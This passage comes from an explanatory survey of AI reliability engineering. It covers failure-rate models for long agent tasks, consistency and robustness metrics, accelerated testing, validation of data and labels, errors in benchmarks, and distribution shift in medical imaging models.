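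The early evidence fitted the half-life model only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the data, reported that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. It had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence. Ord presented the half-life model as a starting assumption and asked for a formal test.

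Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during a task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

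The difference matters most at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is just under nine minutes with a constant failure rate but about half a minute with κ = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Zhao then showed that these curves cannot reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a constant failure rate on each kind. It fails most of the long hard tasks, so its successes at long durations are mainly on easy ones, and the combined curve flattens as if the agent were becoming more careful. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

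Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the rate rises during a task, the two short successes are more likely than the long one. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the main analysis, the estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of two data releases and for nine of ten in the newer one. But the result disappeared for all ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

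It also depends on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this by running a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each at two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model's accuracy fell even more. These were arithmetic puzzles, not agent tasks, but they show that a long task can be harder from the start, which would not be visible in data on final outcomes alone.

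*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The paper treats this as a rising failure rate, but it also reports that agents rarely recover from a mistake, so some of the later wrong steps may be consequences of an earlier error rather than new failures. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but anyone who needs 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks will have to test the system on tasks of that length.

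### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University derived four dimensions of reliability from what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries expect of a system. They defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
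| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
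| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these, from the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five give p̂ = 0.8 and a score of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three in five give 0.04, while five in five and none in five both give 1. An agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so the metric is separate from accuracy. With only five runs, the score tends to be somewhat too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance alone gives some sets of runs many more successes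 than failures, or the reverse.

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's score under altered conditions divided by its normal score. An agent that scores 80% normally and 72% with faulty tools gets 0.9. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% could still score highly.

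The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation. They also ran five rewordings of each request, changed the formats of data and tools, and injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

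Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

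Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but many still performed worse when a request was reworded. The drop was larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. On τ-bench, an airline agent can take only a limited set of actions, so a misreading is less likely to compound.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to reject. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

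In the fault test, each call had a 20% chance of an injected fault, but most of these faults would not reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, an injected fault triggers up to three automatic retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. This low error rate may partly explain why most models scored near the maximum.

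Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The overall score is also not a probability of working without failure, which the researchers say would require agreed failure definitions and operating conditions that agents do not yet have.

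### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only when it is perfect, which no current model achieves on realistic tasks. A model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent and could rightly be certain of every answer. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. If a model always fails on the same tasks, a developer can debug those failures or avoid using the model for those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues expect models to keep falling short of perfect accuracy because researchers build harder benchmarks as models improve.

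The newest model in their study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May 2026. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are newer, and their results give some support to both sides. The gap that Li and colleagues found between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which were nearly equal in accuracy, matches the prediction in the reply. But *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of 467 long workflows, found that leading models' rate of success on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while the difference for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was 26.3 points.

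Greater capability seems to remove much of the inconsistency on tasks well within a model's reach, but inconsistency remains on harder ones. Even a loss of 1.8 percentage points is 18 tasks in every 1,000, which is far too many for a system that has to fail less than once in 1,000 tasks.

### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers cannot wait ten years to learn whether a part lasts ten years. They run it hotter, faster or at a higher voltage than normal, so that it fails sooner, and use a physical model to convert the result into a lifetime under ordinary conditions. Engineers call this accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe three versions of it for AI:

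- Use-rate acceleration runs many more tasks in a given time than users would.
- Input-data acceleration makes the inputs harder, for example with errors, tampered images or an unusual share of rare cases.
- Environment acceleration makes the surroundings worse, with bad weather for a car or broken tools and changed data formats for an agent.

In one laboratory study, researchers attacked an image classifier with increasingly tampered pictures and counted its mistakes while they retrained it. This showed how accuracy fell and recovered, which is more informative than a single score. Another study injected errors into the object detection and positioning software of a simulated self-driving car. Statistical models in which the parts failed independently fitted the results worse, because an error in one part triggered errors in others.

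The injected faults in Rabanser and colleagues' study were a mild form of environment acceleration. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used a harsher form, comparing 16 models on clean tasks and on versions of the same tasks with hazards added to the environment. The five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Retrying did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones in the best of four. For every model that made four attempts, more of the loss came from tasks it could no longer solve at all than from tasks it solved only sometimes. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a clean test would have been a poor way for a buyer with messy systems to choose a model.

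None of these figures is a failure rate in ordinary use. Hardware engineers can often calculate how much faster a part ages at a higher temperature, but there is no comparable law for a language model with broken tools. A tester can still estimate how often a hazard causes failures in ordinary use if records show how often the hazard occurs. If an agent fails 20% of the time when a tool breaks, and a tool breaks in 1% of tasks, broken tools cause failures in about 0.2% of tasks. Without those records, accelerated testing can find weaknesses and check that safeguards respond to them, but it cannot predict how often the weaknesses will cause failures or the safeguards will be needed.

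### Counting failures against exposure

Once a system is in use, engineers can compare its number of failures with how much it has been used. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this method on the self-driving cars from their reliability case, which had 479 disengagements in California between 2017 and 2019. The example is now dated, but few AI systems have a public record of both failures and use.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion | Estimated monthly change in rate |
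|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the lowest incident rate per mile, about a seventh of Zoox's. It had the most incidents in total, but its cars also drove by far the most miles. Incident lists that leave out exposure, here the miles driven, cannot be used to compare companies' incident rates.

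To look for reliability growth, Pan and colleagues modelled each company's disengagement count in month t as a Poisson variable with mean exp(α + βt) × miles driven. The Poisson distribution describes events that occur independently at a given rate. Here α sets the company's starting rate and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time.

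In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Real counts often vary more than this, perhaps because bad months come in clusters or because the cars move to harder routes. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. The dispersion figure in the table would be about 1 if the Poisson model were right. Waymo's was 2.03, so the variance of its monthly counts was about twice what the model predicted. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by the square root of the dispersion.

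The correction changed the conclusion for Waymo. Its β of −0.021 looks like weak evidence of improvement with the uncorrected standard error of 0.011, but with the corrected standard error of 0.016, the trend cannot be distinguished from no change. Cruise (−0.072, standard error 0.012) and Pony AI (−0.146, standard error 0.042) still showed improvement. At Cruise's pace, the rate would fall by about 58% in a year. Zoox showed no trend, but its cars had driven so little that a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

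Pony AI's reliability grew fastest, but its failure rate over the whole period was still more than twice Waymo's. The analysis also cannot show why a rate fell. Engineers may have repaired faults, or a company may have moved its cars to easier roads. The monthly totals also don't show differences between individual cars.

The same calculation would work for an agent, with unsafe tool calls in place of disengagements and task-hours or total tool calls in place of miles. Each record would also need to include the versions of the model, prompt and tools, so that engineers could compare the failure rate before and after a repair.

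## Preventing failures that come from the data

The first item on the checklist in Saria and Subbaswamy's tutorial is whether the available data can answer the question at all. Collecting more examples can fix inadequate data, which has too few examples of some group or condition, but not bad data, which lacks the necessary information.

Suppose a hospital records only temperature and heart rate, and 30% of the patients with one pair of readings develop sepsis. A model has to give all of these patients the same output. If that output is yes or no, it will be wrong for at least 30% of them, however many records the model has learned from. Only another measurement, such as a blood test, can lower this minimum error rate.

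Developers can get some idea of whether a model needs more data by training it on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the error on held-out records is still falling, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off, either the information is missing or the model is too simple to use it, and trying a more flexible model is an easy way to find out which.

### When the average hides a group

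A model that is right in 95% of cases overall may be right in only 60% of the cases from a group that makes up 5% of the total. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 come from this group, and the model gets 200 of them wrong. It makes 300 errors on the other 9,500, an accuracy of 96.8%. The group therefore accounts for 5% of the cases but 40% of the errors, which the overall accuracy does not show.

Saria and Subbaswamy first recommend measuring performance separately on each group of interest. This can require a large test set. A random test set of 1,000 cases would include about 50 members of the group, and the margin of error on their 60% would be about 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 370 members, or 7,400 randomly chosen cases. Seeking out members of the group for the test requires fewer cases, and the results can then be weighted when calculating the overall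 average.

The tutorial's example of such a failure is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software that classifies gender from photographs of faces. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, while no company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

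An audit like this requires someone to name the groups beforehand. If nobody knows which groups matter, Saria and Subbaswamy suggest clustering, in which a program groups similar records so that developers can look for clusters with few training examples. Such a cluster may indicate a problem, but the model may still perform well on it, and the clusters depend on which features the program compares. Clustering also cannot find people who are missing from the data altogether.

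Once developers have found a weak group, they can collect more data on it or change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small. That is normally the average error, or loss:

L = 0.95 × L(majority) + 0.05 × L(minority)

Here, an improvement for the minority counts one-nineteenth as much as an equal improvement for the majority. Developers can give the two groups equal weight, or train the model to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. Neither change adds information, and if the minority has only thirty records, a heavier weight may just lead the model to memorise them. The average may also fall. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% for the minority and slipped from 96.8% to 95.5% for the majority, the average would drop to 94.7%. A team that looked only at the average would then reject a model that had halved the minority's errors.

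Synthetic data can substitute for new data, but they seem most useful where developers already understand the process they are simulating. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations. One explained that records generated from a few real examples cluster around those examples, so the dataset grows but still covers the boundary between the classes poorly. Another trusted simulated depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real ones were unreliable, and a third used synthetic scenarios for events too rare to record.

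### Validating data automatically

Many data faults are ordinary software bugs. In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer describes an outage at Google in which a program that fetched data began to fail on some requests and returned the error code −1 instead of the real value. Since −1 was a valid whole number, nothing looked wrong. The model trained each day on the previous day's data, so it soon learned −1 as a normal value, and its predictions got worse for the affected cases.

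Google's answer, which Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) presented in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, checked several petabytes of data a day across more than 700 systems when Colyer wrote about it. It works as follows:

1. A program examines existing data and drafts a schema, a description of what each feature should look like. The schema states which features must be present, their types and their permitted values. Engineers correct it and keep it under version control like source code.
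2. The program computes statistics for each new batch of data and compares them with the schema. If they conflict, it alerts an engineer, who has to decide whether to repair the data or update the schema, as *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) notes.
3. The program compares the training data with the serving data, meaning the inputs that the model receives in use. It matches individual records to see whether a feature has different values in the two places, and it also compares how often each value occurs.
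4. The program generates artificial data that fit the schema and runs the training code on them. This exposes hidden assumptions, such as code that takes the logarithm of a number that may be negative. About 6% of these runs find an error.

A type check would not have caught the −1, but a range check would have, if an engineer had thought to rule out negative numbers. Changes of format can be just as hard to notice. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) gives the example of a language code that changed from "en-us" to "en-US". Both are text, but a model might treat the second as a new language. A list of permitted values would catch the change.

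For comparing frequencies, Google tried standard statistical distances, but its teams could not tell what threshold to set. It settled on the largest change in the share of any single value:

d = max over v of |P_training(v) − P_serving(v)|

If −1 makes up 0.1% of the training data and 4% of the serving data, d is 3.9 percentage points, and the alert lists −1 as the value responsible. A team that allows changes of up to 1 point would get this alert but would miss a fault that affects only 0.5% of records. The check can also miss a fault once the faulty records have entered the training data, because the two sets then look alike again.

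*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at Meta. A retrained model has to do well on held-out records before it replaces the old one, but those records usually come from the same corrupted batch as the training data, so a bad model passes. Meta already had schema checks, which the researchers call necessary but not sufficient. It also alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. This caused so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

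In data with tens of thousands of features, some are nearly always broken, but this usually does not matter. Shankar and colleagues therefore counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performed worse. Their system, GATE, groups features that tend to move together and compares each day's summary with those of several earlier days individually, so that ordinary weekend changes do not trigger alerts. On data from Instagram, its precision (the share of alerts that were real) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. This improvement is useful because Meta's engineers had stopped reading alerts they did not trust.

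### Finding wrong labels

A record can satisfy every rule in a schema and still have the wrong label. Checking each label by hand is too expensive for most large datasets, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning to choose which ones people should check:

1. Split the data into parts and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has seen the labels it is judging.
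2. For each class, calculate the model's average confidence in that class over the examples that carry its label. If a picture labelled "cheetah" gets a confidence for "tiger" above the tiger average, count it as a probable tiger.
3. Use these counts to estimate what share of all labels is wrong.
4. Subtract the model's highest confidence in any other class from its confidence in the given label. A picture labelled "cheetah" with 5% for cheetah and 90% for tiger scores −0.85. Flag the lowest-scoring examples, up to the estimated share.

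Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Across ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, the error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw.

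The estimated label error rate for ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, was about 6%, but this was a minimum. Experts who examined a sample of the images that the method had not flagged found problems with 16% of them, which puts the total nearer 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was actually a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. The estimates differ partly because a third of the images show objects from several classes, and researchers disagree about when a single label for such an image is an error.

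Using a model to find label errors is also circular. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed an engineer who sends sequences of driving data back for relabelling if the model's loss on them is unusually high. That model learned from labels of the same kind, so it may have learned the same mistakes.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) reports that 61% of the ImageNet images for which none of the 66 classifiers in one group predicted the given label were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. But these images were only 3.8% of the total, so they contained only about 21% of the wrong labels (0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1). For the other four-fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label. Labels that models disagree with are therefore a good place to start looking for errors, but agreement with models is poor evidence that a label is right.

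Checking existing labels does not catch objects that were never labeled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counted 1,835 missing boxes in the training images of Pascal VOC, a dataset in which people drew boxes around objects, but only 29 boxes with the wrong class.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Their term "data cascade" means a data problem that compounds through later stages and causes harm. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade in a project, and 45% had experienced two or more. The participants volunteered, and some were recruited through personal contacts, so these percentages do not measure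 how common cascades are in the industry, and the interviews are more useful for showing how cascades happen.

The commonest kind, which affected 55% of participants, began when a model trained on clean data met the physical world. Models for detecting eye disease failed because of specks of dust on the images. A traffic camera that the weather had nudged slightly could no longer detect violations. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after release. (Changes in conditions after training need methods of their own.)

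Some of the same people were among the 43% whose projects suffered because they had made decisions about data that required expertise they lacked. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The team learned that its data left out most poaching attacks only after release, when patrollers disputed the predictions. Sending patrols to the wrong places could have left other areas open to poachers. No schema would have caught the omission, since each record may have been valid, but talking to the patrollers early might have revealed it.

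Sambasivan and colleagues blame incentives for much of this, because work on models leads to publications and jobs, while work on data brings little recognition. Later interviews suggest that the problem persists. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found that all 15 participants had trouble with the accuracy or reliability of data, and that organisations often put model development first. Gopinath and colleagues heard in 2026 that separate teams are responsible for the data sources, the models and the checks, but nobody is responsible for the chain that connects them. A fault can then pass through several stages that each look correct.

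### Faulty test data

Errors in test data distort measurements of reliability. If 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 trials, so the test cannot show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks out of their main tests because of faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. All agents were more accurate on the remaining tasks than on the full set, and the largest improvement in reliability was in calibration. An agent that solves nine tasks in ten and reports 90% confidence is well calibrated, but if the answer key is wrong for two of the nine, its recorded success rate is 70% and it appears overconfident by 20 percentage points. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that fails a task every time due to a wrong answer key still counts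 as perfectly consistent.

Careful review before release can miss such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents, had gone through human review, automated auditing and deliberate attempts to cheat. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that 28 of the tasks needed repair. In 57% of these, the instructions and the grading program did not match. For example, one program required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions did not mention this requirement. Other tasks depended on software or websites that had since changed, or allowed too little time or memory.

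| Test data | Share with errors | Results after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images (Volkov and colleagues) | About 12% | Accuracy up by as much as 1.2% for ordinary classifiers and 5–6% for language models that accept images |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Buchanan and colleagues) | 31% | Accuracy up by over 10 points; agents moved by up to three ranks |
| τ-bench airline tasks (Rabanser and colleagues) | 48% | Higher accuracy, better calibration |

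The gain of over 10 points on Terminal-Bench probably applies to the agents that benefited most. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to all 19 agents implies a gain of 4 to 5 points for an agent that previously scored between 50% and 70%, and the two weakest agents did slightly worse. The ImageNet gains are partly due to more lenient scoring, which accepts any of the correct labels for an image.

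Correcting the labels in a test set often changes the ranking of models very little. Northcutt and colleagues found no change in ranking on ImageNet as a whole. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that had ranked last rose to first. Larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' common mistakes. The reversal may be this large partly because a mid-sized model proposed the corrections. A company whose data are noisier than ImageNet could still choose the worse model by testing on uncorrected labels.

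Developers often make benchmarks harder by keeping only the examples that current models fail, but this also raises the proportion of examples with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and Guo found that 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

### Data for language models

The same problems occur in the less tidy data used for language models. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher when graded against the corrected answers.

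Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to tell a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. They borrowed a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model gives the official answer:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models do better, so d = 1 fits the results. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and d = 0 fits better.

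Land and Bikel applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, weighing other models' opinions, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys, so the check is partly circular. In one item, the answer marked as better stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Later benchmarks had copied some of the errors unchanged from older datasets.

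There are signs that such errors also reach training. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so its mistakes can shape what the language model learns. One high-scoring reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, which may have included the benchmark items or very similar ones. They may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the answers alone. Either way, part of its high score comes from agreeing with wrong labels.

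Text written by other models is another concern. A participant in Gopinath and colleagues' interviews called it "silver data" at best and warned of models training endlessly on their own output, with nothing outside to correct them. This is one practitioner's worry rather than a measured effect, but the same circularity limits the use of models to judge labels. If developers recorded which text came from people and which from models, they could at least test whether the difference matters.

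## Preventing failures when conditions change after training

A model trained on complete, correctly labelled records can still fail in a place unlike the one the records came from. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on the NIH images, another on the Mount Sinai images and a third on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

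The table gives each network's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

| Trained on | New patients, same source | The other hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

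The models performed significantly worse outside their training hospitals in three of the five comparisons. Saria and Subbaswamy overstate this result when they describe a model that did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Each model trained on data from a single hospital did significantly worse at only one of the two outside sites. These models' lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

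The highest AUC, 0.931, is the most misleading. It belongs to the network trained on images from both hospitals, and most of that network's apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would be enough to get an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within each hospital, the network did about as well as the ones trained on a single hospital, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

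Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished, without error, portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used different makes of scanner, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis even within one hospital.

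To test whether the networks were exploiting such cues, the researchers drew samples of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied how those cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who chose the network with the best score at the two hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

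Part of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than was used elsewhere. Testing at an outside hospital also does not reveal shortcuts that exist everywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss patients who do not have one yet.

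Later studies found similar drops, though not for every change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but moving models from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. Changes in how often one hospital ran certain blood tests lowered it by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no data shift.

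In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, standard networks had F1 scores up to 0.19 lower on images from a children's hospital in Hainan than on a public dataset from Guangzhou. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The Hainan hospital also diagnosed pneumonia differently, so differences in labelling may again explain part of the gap.

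### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Each kind of shift changes a different part of the joint distribution of the inputs (X) and the answer (Y).

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the chance of each answer for a given input, P(Y|X), does not. A model trained on middle-aged patients moves to a hospital with older ones, but the risk at each age is the same.
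- Label shift: the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, but P(X|Y) does not. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) itself changes. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of COVID-19, where the same symptoms and scans came to imply a different severity as people got vaccinated and new variants appeared.
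- Policy shift: people change the rule by which they act. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that learns to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis. If the hospital then requires the test for more patients, the order means much less.

Policy shift is a cause, whereas the other three describe its effects on the data. To the sepsis model, the new testing rule looks like concept shift, because the same input now carries a different risk. (A model's own decisions can also change policy, which complicates updating it.)

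Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that if an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the answer, a change in that factor can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. Some assumption about what stays the same is therefore unavoidable. *Causality matters in medical imaging* concludes that learning from the training data is "arguably pointless" without one.

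### Reactive and proactive methods

Reactive methods adapt a model with data from the new setting. For label shift, the only new information needed is how common the condition is there:

P_new(Y|X) ∝ P_old(Y|X) × P_new(Y) / P_old(Y)

Suppose a model trained on images of which 30% showed pneumonia gives an X-ray a 60% chance of showing it. At a clinic where 3% of images show pneumonia, the corrected chance is about 10%. For covariate shift, developers can reweight the training records instead. If patients over 80 make up 10% of the training data but 30% of the new hospital's patients, each training record from a patient over 80 counts three times. Reweighting can't help if the training data included nobody over 80.

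Developers can also retrain the model with labelled cases from the new hospital. In Toronto, training on combined data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals.

A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals can't collect data from all of them before training, and it can't collect data from the future. Monitoring may detect a shift once the model is in use, but by then some patients will have received wrong predictions. Saria and Subbaswamy therefore wanted proactive methods, in which developers specify the changes they expect and build a model whose predictions don't depend on those changes.

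### Graph surgery

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) proposed a proactive method called the graph surgery estimator. Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease risk. The hospital has no record of who smokes.

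1. The developers draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects.
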